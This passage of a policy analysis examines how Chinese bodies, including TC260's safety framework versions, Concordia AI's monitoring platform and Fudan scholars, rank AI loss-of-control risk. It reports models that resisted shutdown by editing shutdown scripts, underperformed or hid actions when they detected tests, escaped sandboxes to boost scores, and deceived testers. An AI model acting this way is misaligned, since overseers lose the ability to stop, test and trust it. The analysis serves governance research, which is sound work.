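I-AIIG's *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), a ten-page overview, focuses mainly on the gap between the speed of AI development and governments' ability to manage it, rather than the gap between rich and poor countries.

A search of the English text found three warnings about loss of control or runaway technology. I-AIIG says that highly autonomous systems have already shown tendencies towards deception and self-replication, and calls keeping AI under human control a key challenge. "AI divide" appears once, in a description of Chinese foreign policy, and "digital divide" once, in a passage on groups led by developing countries.

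I-AIIG makes four recommendations. Governments should:

- try flexible forms of regulation, such as supervised trials of new products
- cooperate on shared interests even while they compete
- give scientists and industry groups a larger role, and turn companies' voluntary promises into commitments that outsiders can check
- measure how well countries govern AI

None of the four mentions loss of control or the AI divide by name. The second comes closest to loss of control, because it identifies AI safety and alignment as common interests and proposes regular talks on them. Fudan suggested starting cooperation with misuse and cyberattacks, so I-AIIG gives misalignment a clearer place in diplomacy.

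I-AIIG also criticises the idea of "development first, governance later". It argues that policymakers wrongly treat growth and regulation as opposites and so fail to build safety into new technology from the start. This is a different reading of the balancing formula. If developers test a model for deception while building it, the test is an ordinary part of engineering, like testing a car's brakes, and officials have less reason to see it as a burden on innovation.

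The proposed measurements would still include growth. They would identify countries with strong technology and weak regulation, and also countries with "advanced governance but insufficient innovation". A government could therefore score badly for doing too little to develop AI, even if its safety rules worked well.

The institutes' missions probably explain much of the difference. Fudan's centre exists partly to work with the Global South, while I-AIIG has long discussed AI safety with Western experts. Chinese institutions can support the same official formula and still draw attention to different dangers.

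### Does wider access make AI harder to control?

Open models are the clearest example of this conflict. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them if the model later proves dangerous, and other people can remove the safeguards. I-AIIG says the spread of open models has greatly increased the risk of misuse.

Yao and colleagues warn that AI without proper safeguards could help non-experts make biological weapons. They also want China to promote DeepSeek and other open models abroad, but they don't discuss whether doing so could make such misuse more likely. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China does make the connection in DigiChina's forum, noting that releasing open models becomes riskier as they grow more powerful. She expects China to require more testing before release but not to abandon open models yet. Rebecca Arcesati mentions media reports that China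 may restrict foreign access to some open models, though the motive could be to protect Chinese technology rather than prevent misalignment.

Most of the projects in Fudan's report add little to the risk of losing control of AI. In Uganda, a local team used Alibaba's Qwen 3 to build Sunflower, a model that covers 31 Ugandan languages. China's weather service has installed an early warning system for natural disasters in seven countries. The risk comes from models near the frontier, especially those that can act on their own for long periods.

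Keeping poorer countries out of AI also creates safety risks. An AI agent that escaped its operators could copy itself to badly defended servers anywhere, and a government without specialists might not notice. Such a government would also have to rely on foreign companies' claims about the models its hospitals and ministries use. Open-weight models can help because local researchers with the necessary computers and skills can test them without the developer's permission.

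This is a good argument for teaching people to evaluate models, which general AI training may not do. A Chinese workshop in Shanghai in October 2025 had 38 participants from 21 countries. Yao and colleagues list its subjects as inclusive development, global governance, ethics, industrial uses and education. A planned AI security network between China and Southeast Asian countries looks more relevant, since it would cover safety evaluations, warnings about model risks and joint emergency responses.

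Wider access to AI and control over it can support each other if countries receive the means to test and contain AI along with the models, but they conflict when developers release frontier models faster than anyone can learn to manage them. They also compete for money and diplomats' time, and safety is only one of the four areas for cooperation in Fudan's plan.

### A neglected risk or a sales pitch?

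Yao and colleagues argue that Western countries wrote most of the main international rules on AI and systematically overlooked the needs of poorer countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expresses a similar concern in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), where he says that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

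The charge of neglect is too broad if it includes every Western-led synthesis, since the first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, listed a global divide in AI research among its risks. But the charge has some merit. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that the threat of exclusion matters more to people in countries without leading AI laboratories, which is most of the world. Someone who can't afford a useful model has a problem now, whatever happens with AGI.

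Schaefer emphasises what China stands to gain. She sees popular Chinese open models as a rare opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. She also describes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, as a way to steer the Global South towards Chinese technology. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the founders include 10 African and 12 Asian countries.

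Chinese state media use the divide in much the same way. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on China.org.cn, argues that a technology should be judged by how people govern it and who may use it. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Those 1,000 places a year would give each of the organisation's other 28 founders about 36 if nobody else took part. This is a modest response to a gap that Fudan describes as a threat to the international order.

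Dong of Tsinghua CISS observes that countries and companies promote accounts of AI risk that suit their own interests. This applies both to an American laboratory that warns about rivals' open models and to a Chinese institute that warns about exclusion. A self-interested warning can still be true, and much of Fudan's evidence for the divide comes from UN agencies, which have no commercial interest in Chinese products.

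Fudan's proposed remedies deserve more suspicion. Yao and colleagues call open models a "core advantage" for Chinese companies expanding abroad. They warn that Western cloud services can lock customers in, but they present a Cambodian company's "sovereign cloud", built on Huawei's technology, as progress towards self-reliance. The data may stay in Cambodia, but the company could still find it expensive to leave Huawei. Yao and colleagues say that cooperation shouldn't create new dependence, and they oppose contracts that force a country to cut ties with other suppliers. Applying those principles to Huawei would mean asking what it would cost the company to switch.

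## Which Chinese reports put loss of control near the top?

The Chinese publications that give loss of control the most weight come from expert committees, university scholars and AI safety researchers, many of whom work closely with foreign colleagues. None of these publications ranks all AI risks and puts loss of control first, but some propose powers to stop dangerous AI work, and others report tests of new models for signs of loss of control.

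These reports agree much less about how to address loss of control. A group of philosophers at Fudan University doubts that people could keep a superintelligence under control, and suggests negotiating a contract with it instead.

### An emergency plan from the World Internet Conference

The Cyberspace Administration of China organises the World Internet Conference, the country's highest-profile forum on internet governance. On 8 November 2025 the conference's AI committee released *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. The report's leaders were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who is also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at Cambridge, according to China Daily (2025). About 40 experts from Chinese and foreign institutions contributed.

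They warn that rapidly advancing AI could endanger strategic stability, international security and "even human survival". Concordia AI reports that they discuss loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, alongside cyberattacks and the misuse of AI to develop weapons. They therefore place loss of control and misuse together at the top level.

The experts also want countries to agree on which "uncontrollable risks" could threaten humanity. The agreement would include joint restrictions on using AI in sensitive work on missiles and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like TC260's framework, this proposal treats weapons that people would build on purpose as a problem of control. Such restrictions would do little about a misaligned system whose goals did not involve weapons.

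The evidence in an early section of the Chinese edition is about more familiar dangers. The section cites 11,079 incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in the year to June 2024, and a 118% rise in deepfakes during 2024. The agency counts cyber incidents of every kind, so its total is weak evidence about AI and no evidence about loss of control.

The proposals are more relevant to loss of control. The experts recommend cross-border early warning, with shared tools and platforms for testing models. They also want international emergency protocols that would suspend risky experiments and halt a model's deployment when someone identifies a catastrophic risk.

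Suppose a laboratory found that its new model had copied itself to outside servers during a test. Shared tools would let foreign experts repeat the test, and the protocol would then require the laboratory to stop. Enforcing that would be difficult because the experts want the system to centre on the United Nations, which can't normally give orders to a company. The laboratory's own government might also suspect that its rivals just wanted to slow it down.

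The experts prefer the UN because they object to how few countries take part in current cross-border evaluations of the most advanced models. They treat wider participation as part of safety, so the AI divide and loss of control compete less for priority in their plan than in Fudan's report on global governance.

Two CAICT employees are listed as having supplied content or comments, but 16 days later CAICT published its medium-low ranking for loss of control. Being listed doesn't mean they endorsed the report. The two documents differ most over timing, since an emergency protocol is useful only if governments agree on it before an emergency.

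In March 2026, Zeng chaired a meeting in Beijing where committee members and more than 50 experts discussed the framework for another report, on understanding and governing frontier AI risks (World Internet Conference, 2026).

### A legal power to stop AI development

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has made a similar proposal within China. In a journal essay that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025, Zhou argues that the State Council, China's central government, should have the authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. Zhou calls this a "safety valve" and justifies it by citing leading AI scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival.

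Zhou's safety valve would apply to development, so the State Council could use it while a model was still in training and reach models that the filing rules miss.

The hard part is deciding when to use this power. Zhou wants strict criteria so that officials can't abuse it. Without them, a vague threat to "security" could justify stopping almost any company. But if the criteria required proof of serious harm, the government might have to wait until it was too late. A workable rule would probably depend on warning signs in tests, such as a model that repeatedly evades shutdown.

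Most of the essay argues for a comprehensive AI law and isn't about catastrophic risk. The law would cover AI from design to retirement, promote its development, and prevent public and private bodies from using it to expand their power improperly. Zhou rejects developing AI first and regulating it later, and also argues that China needs good regulation to gain influence over global rules.

This is one scholar's proposal, although Zhou led one of the two groups of scholars that drafted model AI laws, and the academy is a state institution. The safety valve would come after the comprehensive law, which may be a long way off. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese legal experts disagree on whether the country needs an AI law now.

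### Red lines for developers

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework offers more concrete warning signs. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, and Concordia AI released it in July 2025 as a guide for companies that develop general-purpose models. The framework makes loss of control one of four main categories of severe risk, alongside misuse, accidents and systemic risks, which is a more prominent place than it has in TC260's framework.

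The framework takes developers from identifying risks to reducing and governing them. Along the way, they compare each model with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark limits it shouldn't cross. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai lists the areas these lines cover. Besides cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and manipulation, they include:

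- strategic deception and scheming, when a model misleads people in order to achieve a goal
- uncontrolled AI research, when AI systems develop other AI systems without effective supervision
- self-replication, when a model copies itself to other machines
- collusion between AI systems

None of these four needs a malicious user. Defining loss of control by them is more practical than focusing on self-awareness, as CAICT does, because a tester can check whether a model copied its own files without first deciding whether it is conscious.

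Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 leading models against these lines in an accompanying technical report. The February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), again covers deception, uncontrolled research and self-replication, and recommends ways to protect AI systems against "out-of-control risks".

The work follows what the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls the "45-degree law". Every gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, praised the idea in July 2025.

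Developers don't have to follow the framework. At the same conference, CAICT and its allies updated voluntary safety commitments that 22 companies had signed. The companies promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but Concordia AI notes that the text doesn't define those risks. A company could therefore keep its promise without testing for deception or self-replication.

### What the monitoring scores show

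Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Loss of control is one of the four risks it covers, along with cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical risks. The platform scores models on capability and safety and gives them a Risk Index.

The platform's first report covered the third quarter of 2025. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform*, the highest Risk Index rose over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

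Loss of control rose fastest, but this doesn't make it the greatest of the four risks. A rise from 2 to 3 and a rise from 40 to 60 are both increases of 50%. The figures are also cumulative maximums, which cannot fall. If the riskiest new model scored 20 in January, 30 in June and 15 in December, the cumulative maximum would be 20, then 30, then 30 again. A single developer can raise the maximum. The risk from xAI's Grok models increased sharply in this category, while the risk from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low.

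Concordia AI includes honesty in its score for loss of control, treating dishonesty as an early warning sign because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty test, and 30% of all the models tested scored below 50. These are poor results, but a model can be dishonest for ordinary reasons, such as a tendency to please the user, and still be easy to switch off.

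According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026, while safety against loss of control stagnated. One likely explanation is that developers know how to train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but have no equally reliable way to make it honest about its aims. Because capabilities kept improving, this stagnation falls short of the 45-degree law, which holds that safety should improve at the same pace as capabilities.

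Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. On 12 August it announced that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The headline refers to risk indices in general, so it doesn't show that loss of control rose more than the other risks. If version 2.0 uses different tests, they could also account for some of the increase, unless Concordia AI rescored the older models with them.

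Despite these limits, the monitoring results are a better reason to worry about loss of control than a warning about superintelligence, because they concern models people already use. They also weaken the case for treating loss of control as a distant problem that needs only long-term observation.

### Fudan's philosophers reject the usual scale

Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) criticise the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the framework that Concordia AI co-wrote for assuming that experts can identify a risk, measure it and then manage it. They think this approach fails for superintelligence. Their report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing Risks and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), came out in July 2026 through Fudan's CGAIG and an ethics institute at the same university.

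Yang and colleagues argue that nobody could estimate the probability of harm from a superintelligence, because its behaviour would be unpredictable and people's dependence on it would keep changing. It would also shape the feelings and values of the people judging the risk. The philosophers borrow the German thinker Peter Sloterdijk's idea that human life takes place within shared "spheres", such as a couple or a nation. AI would create new spheres, and they call the resulting danger "spherical risk".

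Their main example is a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot and died by suicide two months later. His father sued Google. The case is serious, but it involved an existing chatbot, so it doesn't support their claim that ordinary risk management works for today's AI and fails only for more advanced systems. Their objection about probability is also weaker against red lines than against a formula like CAICT's, because a developer doesn't need to know how likely a model is to copy itself before deciding that it must never do so.

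Yang and colleagues place superintelligence in a class of 存在论风险, meaning risks that change the basic way people exist. "Ontological risk" is a closer translation than "existential risk", which could mislead English-speaking readers because in AI safety it usually means extinction or a permanent catastrophe. Yang and colleagues put AI deception in the lower, "empirical" class, together with misinformation and filter bubbles, although Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI treat deception as a central warning sign.

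The report also has a table that sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation, with the ultimate aim of making China a leading power in science and technology. It lists value alignment and privacy as examples of issues that engineers can solve and that wouldn't cause a social crisis, and fairness and the divide between groups as examples of issues that might cause one. Misalignment therefore seems to rank as less serious than inequality in this table, even though the report is about superintelligence.

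#### A contract with a superintelligence

For practical control, Yang and colleagues propose that an AI system should recognise moral conflicts and hand them to people. Suppose a robot must break down a door to save somebody, but its rules forbid damaging property. The process would have five steps:

1. The system monitors what is happening.
2. It measures "friction", a sign that its existing rules don't fit the situation.
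3. It marks the conflicting instructions as both valid, which stops it from reasoning its way to an arbitrary conclusion.
4. It pauses, and a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides.
5. The decision becomes a new rule for the system.

To measure friction, the system would compare its own prediction errors with those of a reference model:

Friction = sum of (current model's prediction loss − reference model's prediction loss)

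Prediction loss measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. If the current model's loss were 0.2 higher on each of 50 pieces of text, the total increase would be 10. With a threshold of 8, the system would have to stop.

This could help an AI system that was uncertain and willing to ask for advice. But a misaligned system might plan something harmful with complete confidence, leaving little friction to measure. It might also hide the conflict from the committee. Yang and colleagues want the process to catch at least 90% of moral conflicts. Missing one conflict in ten could be acceptable in ordinary hospital disputes, but it would be far too high a failure rate if a single mistake could permanently end human control.

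For the more distant future, they go further and propose that people and superintelligent systems revise the contract between them together, with one vote for each person and each superintelligence. They reason that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to obey commands from people who couldn't enforce them.

The contract could fail for the same reason, since a system strong enough to ignore a command could ignore an agreement too. Equal votes would be hard to define, because a system that could make a million copies of itself might claim a million votes. The plan also conflicts with the committee's role, which is to guarantee that people have the final say.

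Yang and colleagues make a better argument about timing. They retell an ancient Chinese story in which a ruler ignores the physician Bian Que's repeated warnings about an illness that is easy to treat while it is near the skin but incurable once it reaches the bone marrow. They conclude that AI regulators should consider how a risk develops as well as its current level. This counts directly against any ranking that gives loss of control a low priority because the technology is immature.

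### The scientists' statements

Chinese and foreign scientists have also discussed loss of control at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started these meetings in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

The July 2025 statement from Shanghai prioritizes loss of control more clearly than almost any other document with Chinese authors. The signatories warn of growing evidence that advanced future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". They ask developers to show that their most advanced models are safe, and call for verifiable global red lines and more research on AI that is safe by design. Concordia AI found the statement more urgent than earlier ones, which mostly described future risks, because it describes some existing systems as already able and inclined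 to undermine their creators' control.

The Chinese signatories included Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhu Yibo (a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun) and researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The foreign signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Dan Hendrycks.

The next meeting, in London in April 2026, focused on attacks by people who use AI. The scientists asked governments to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the spread of techniques for biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Two foreign organisations, the Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, hosted the meeting.

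The scientists may have been just as worried about loss of control as before. They may have changed the subject because misuse seemed a closer danger, or one on which rival governments could more easily cooperate. Still, a reader who had only the London statement would conclude that misuse was their top concern.

### Do these authors represent Chinese opinion?

The World Internet Conference shows that experts can be concerned about AI risks that get little political attention. China Daily (2025) reports that the conference's AI committee is permanent and that its chief chair is the founder of Alibaba Cloud. But the official accounts of the 2025 summit's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss AI safety. Concordia AI concludes that experts, not top leaders, drove the interest in frontier risks, though it thinks the report could still influence the internet regulator.

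Asia Society, an American research organisation, found a similar gap the following summer. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), it judges that Chinese regulators still focus mainly on information security and content rules. It thinks proposals about loss of control are unlikely to gain support, and contrasts them with proposals to stop malicious uses of AI in cyber, biological and chemical fields. It also finds that leading Chinese AI laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. These are impressions from one conference, but they are consistent with the tests Chinese companies must run before launching a chatbot.

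Several of these authors, including Xue Lan and Fu Ying, do have access to officials. An expert from the China Electronics Standardization Institute helped advise on Fudan's report. Around the Shanghai meeting in 2025, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership body. Hinton told the vice minister that AI must remain under human control. The official accounts don't specify which risks they discussed, so the meetings are evidence of access more than of influence.

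These publications are also less independent of each other than they look. Xue, Yao and Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, all signed the Shanghai statement and belong to the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Concordia AI contributed to both the framework and the monitoring results, and wrote the summaries that many foreign readers rely on. Concern about loss of control has serious advocates in China, some of them close to government, but a fairly small group accounts for much of what foreigners read about it.

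## Has loss of control moved up in official Chinese thinking since 2024?

Official Chinese documents and speeches give loss of control much more attention than they did in 2024, but regulators don't yet require AI companies to pass a test for it. In September 2024, TC260's framework gave it one sentence at the end of its list of risks. A year later the committee made preventing it one of the framework's five principles, and in 2026 Xi Jinping spoke about it in public.

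The three versions of TC260's framework are the best evidence on whether loss of control has become a higher priority, because the same committee issued them a year apart for much the same readers. More mentions of loss of control don't prove that it has, since other risks may have gained attention just as fast. A higher priority also doesn't create a legal duty.

### From one sentence to a principle

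TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts risks into two classes, inherent and application. It lists loss of control last among the application risks, in an ethics group that also covers discrimination, the AI divide and disruption of the social order. TC260 warns that AI might in future acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

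Information content comes first in the same class. TC260 warns that AI-generated content can threaten national security and "ideological security", and later adds entries on "cognitive warfare" and on personalised services that trap people in "information cocoons". Its technical measures against ethical risks begin with filtering training data and checking outputs, which can reduce discrimination but wouldn't stop a system that had copied itself to another computer.

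In version 2.0, from September 2025, TC260 listed nearly thirty risks and added a third class, derivative risks, for wider effects such as job losses and energy use. It moved loss of control into this class under the heading of AI "self-awareness", and added a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. The scenario was much the same as before, but the countermeasures were more specific. TC260 wrote that humans should keep final authority over decisions, and proposed circuit breakers, which cut off a system when something goes badly wrong, and one-click control, which lets an operator step in at once.

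Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 of the framework to a "declaration" and version 2.0 to an "instruction manual". Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures covering the stages of an AI system's life. For example, developers should be able to return a model to an earlier version, which would help if an update made the model misbehave, provided the model hadn't already spread elsewhere.

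Version 2.0 also introduced the five risk levels, which depend on a system's level of intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use. According to SESEC, version 1.0 included only the idea of grading AI systems. Considering intelligence lets a regulator treat a highly autonomous system as risky before it has harmed anyone, which a method based on past incidents can't do. The other two factors could lower the grade of the systems that worry safety researchers. If a laboratory let only 50 of its own staff use its most capable model, the model would rate high on intelligence and very low on scale, and its final level would depend on how the regulator combined the factors.

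### What changed in version 3.0

In version 3.0, TC260 keeps the three classes and puts some form of loss of control in each. The most important addition is an inherent risk called "behaviour deviating from expectations". It covers cases where a model, to finish a task, breaks rules, takes system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceives its testers, hides its real abilities or refuses a user's instructions.

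TC260 supports this entry with industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

- Some models refused to stop after a shutdown command and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue their task.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.

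It concludes that such behaviour creates new problems for interrupting AI systems and trusting safety tests. TC260 also mentions misalignment directly, warning that a model insufficiently aligned during training may not properly understand safety rules.

In 2024 the committee described a future AI that might become self-aware. In 2026 it described things that models had already done, none of which requires consciousness. This also weakens CAICT's case for its medium-low rating of November 2025. CAICT was rating a more extreme scenario, but the early stages of that scenario now look less distant.

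The application class has another example under cybersecurity, where TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate goal could form the intention to attack a computer system and carry out the attack by itself. This entry describes loss of control in the narrow sense, but a reader who searched only for *shikong* could miss it. The derivative class still includes AI that escapes human control altogether. In the preface, TC260 says that AI has begun to improve itself and people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their foresight and control.

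| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | The same three |
| Place of loss of control | Last application risk | Derivative class and one of five principles | All three classes and one of five principles |
| Wording | AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" | AI "self-awareness" after a sudden leap in intelligence | Models that refuse instructions, deceive testers or attack other systems; AI that escapes human control |
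| Place of information content | First application risk | Still a major focus | Illegal output appears among inherent risks; application risks open with agents, robots and cybersecurity |
| Measures | Data filtering and output checks come first for ethical risks | Final human decision authority, circuit breakers, one-click control | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response and a separate framework for agent risks |
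| Grading | Idea only | Five levels based on three factors | The same three factors, with measures matched to the level |

Some of the movement in the table is weak evidence of a change in priority, because the classes follow a technical sequence. Within the group on models, unexpected behaviour comes last of four, after hallucination, unreliable safeguards and attacks through malicious instructions. The change of class still matters because TC260 now treats part of the problem as a defect in the model. That makes developers responsible for it, whereas nobody in particular is responsible for a distant effect on society.

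The changes in the principles are better evidence, since no technical sequence explains them. Version 1.0 had four principles, none of them about loss of control. The biggest step came in 2025, when version 2.0 added a fifth principle on preventing it. Version 3.0 keeps this principle under the title "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", and singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a prominent risk. TC260 has also added threats to human survival and development to the list of dangers that call for timely action, which in 2024 covered national security, the public interest and individual rights.

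Information content no longer comes first among the application risks, but this doesn't mean that officials care less about it. In 2025, Sheehan and Singer described the Party's focus on it as "unwavering", and companies still have to meet the separate content standard before they launch a chatbot. TC260 can focus its framework on newer problems because other rules already deal with forbidden content.

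Officials' comments on version 3.0 suggest that everyday compliance remains a more immediate concern than loss of control. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the internet regulator's data and technology centre, told state media that two areas needed attention. One was routine professional testing to find poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails. The other was coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information protection. Stronger guardrails could help contain a misbehaving model, but Wang didn't mention shutdown or deception.

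### What China's leaders have said

Chinese leaders began talking more openly about AI risks before 2026. At Davos in early 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of China's top seven leaders, called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected threat. AI Safety in China reports that he compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. His warning was more about a race between countries than about AI systems that disobey people.

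The newsletter AI Safety in China also reports concern about loss of control in a 2025 essay that repeated the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable". The slogan is weak evidence, because officials use "controllable" in several senses.

In January 2026 Xi raised the danger of losing control at a Politburo study session. According to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's forum, he was discussing future technologies in general. In June, Premier Li Qiang (not the legal scholar of the same name who wrote Tsinghua CISS's glossary entry) spoke specifically about AI at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, warning that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). The OECD's text is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so it is better evidence of his general message than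 of his exact words. It also lists job disruption, security threats and ethical lapses as risks.

In July, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that, with AI advancing at a staggering speed, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (translation from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Arcesati calls the speech Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

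The fifth principle in version 3.0 lists the same measures as Xi's speech, in almost the same words. TC260 had adopted the principle ten months before the speech, so its concern about loss of control predates Xi's remarks. The shared wording is weaker evidence of that concern, since the drafters were probably following the leader's language, as Chinese official bodies usually do. The examples of models that resist shutdown are more likely to reflect the drafters' own reading of the evidence.

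On 10 September, four days before TC260 released version 3.0, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had warned of risks from loss of control and from the use of AI in biology. The regulator's warnings carry more weight than a scholar's because it also runs the filing system for chatbots, but a warning doesn't change what companies have to file.

Two weeks later Xi raised the subject at the White House. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that he urged safeguards while President Trump resisted curbs on AI. Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) describes the Chinese government's account of the talks, in which Xi offered to continue the two countries' AI dialogue and to work together against the misuse and abuse of AI. Human control was therefore the general aim, but the joint work he proposed concerned what people do with AI.

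### What does Xi mean by loss of control?

Analysts disagree about what worries Xi. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American organisation that wants an international halt to superintelligence development. It reads Xi's July speech as a warning that AI could escape human control, and includes it in a collection of statements that show China's willingness to cooperate. This is a natural reading, but MIRI has a reason to prefer it, because a halt would be impossible without China.

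Arcesati is more cautious. She thinks "loss of control" in the speech probably refers to AI systems going wrong, and that Xi may have become more worried about unpredictable behaviour. She finds a hint of this in his distinction between inherent and secondary risks, since an inherent risk comes from the model itself. But she doesn't think the speech or other policy signals clearly show that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about misalignment.

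Her main reason for doubt is an essay that the Party's leading theory journal published the day before the speech. She argues that if the essay reflects the leadership's view, the Party is moving towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement, subjectivity and power.

Suppose a city let AI decide all its welfare claims, and after ten years no official knew how to judge a claim without it. The system might do exactly what its designers wanted, so nothing would be misaligned, but people would have lost control in the wider sense. The city could prevent this by keeping trained officials in charge of decisions, while research on deception or shutdown wouldn't help.

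Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift" in the emphasis on safety. She cites its prominent place in the July speech and the more substantive attention Xi gave it at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier. She leaves open whether the motives are strategic and whether action will follow. In her account, China still focuses on how people apply AI and asks little of those who develop the underlying models.

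Version 3.0 appeared after these analysts wrote, and it somewhat supports the technical reading. TC260 begins its principle on preventing loss of control with the behaviour of agents, and elsewhere it describes models that deceive testers and refuse to stop. These are problems of misalignment and of loss of control in the narrow sense. But the principle also covers misuse, and the drafters' concerns can't establish what Xi had in mind. Chinese officials could easily hold both concerns.

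Arcesati suggests watching what follows the speech. Faster technical safety research would point to concern about how models behave, while tighter regulation of the industry could serve many purposes, including political ones.

### TC260's work on agents

TC260 has done its most detailed work on agents. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained why in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Upgraded Again"). Since late 2025, large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so what an agent does online can now affect the physical world. Version 3.0 therefore lists agents and robots as separate groups of risks.

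Most of the agent risks are operational. TC260 divides them into four types:

- **Identity and permissions:** someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it too much access.
- **Planning:** the agent misunderstands what the user wants, drifts from the planned route or has its goal hijacked.
- **Tools:** an attacker tampers with a tool the agent uses, or with the data the tool returns.
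- **Memory:** false or stolen memories lead to bad decisions or data leaks.

Planning errors come closest to misalignment, since an agent can misread its instructions without any attacker. The other three mainly concern attackers and careless administrators. An appendix on managing agent risks takes up nine of the 48 pages in the framework's Chinese version, while the technical measures against all derivative risks, including AI that escapes human control, take up about one. This is partly because engineers already know how to restrict an agent's permissions.

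TC260's earlier study of agents, published in spring 2026, had a similar balance. According to Concordia AI, the 90-page report covers 11 threats to how agents perceive, plan, remember and act. It proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Their subjects include security testing, connections between agents, cooperation among several agents and the classification of agent applications. A basic security framework will probably come first.

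Those standards could still reduce the danger of losing control. If an agent can open only the files it needs and must ask a person before sending money, it can do less damage whatever its aims are. Such limits work less well against an agent that looks for ways around them, a behaviour TC260 describes among the inherent risks. The proposed standard on security testing would be the natural place to test for this, but only if the drafters include tests in which an agent has something to gain by avoiding shutdown.

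The committee has the organisational capacity to write such tests. It recently set up a working group on AI safety. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended the group's meeting in May. They discussed 16 proposed national standards. Concordia AI has joined the group, so at least one member has a strong interest in loss of control.

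### Guidance, standards and law

The framework is guidance and is not legally binding. Wen calls it a yardstick that regulators can use when they supervise companies, and he thinks companies that follow it will earn more trust from customers. Geopolitechs describes it as a way for the internet regulator to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules.

Its greatest practical effect may come through standards, and these have advanced furthest on subjects other than loss of control:

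- **Content and training data:** the national standard on generative AI services is already in force.
- **Emergency response:** TC260 issued its guidelines a week after version 2.0, and AI Safety in China notes that they do not explicitly address frontier risks.
- **Risk grading:** when TC260 released version 2.0, it was still recruiting experts to help write a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications.
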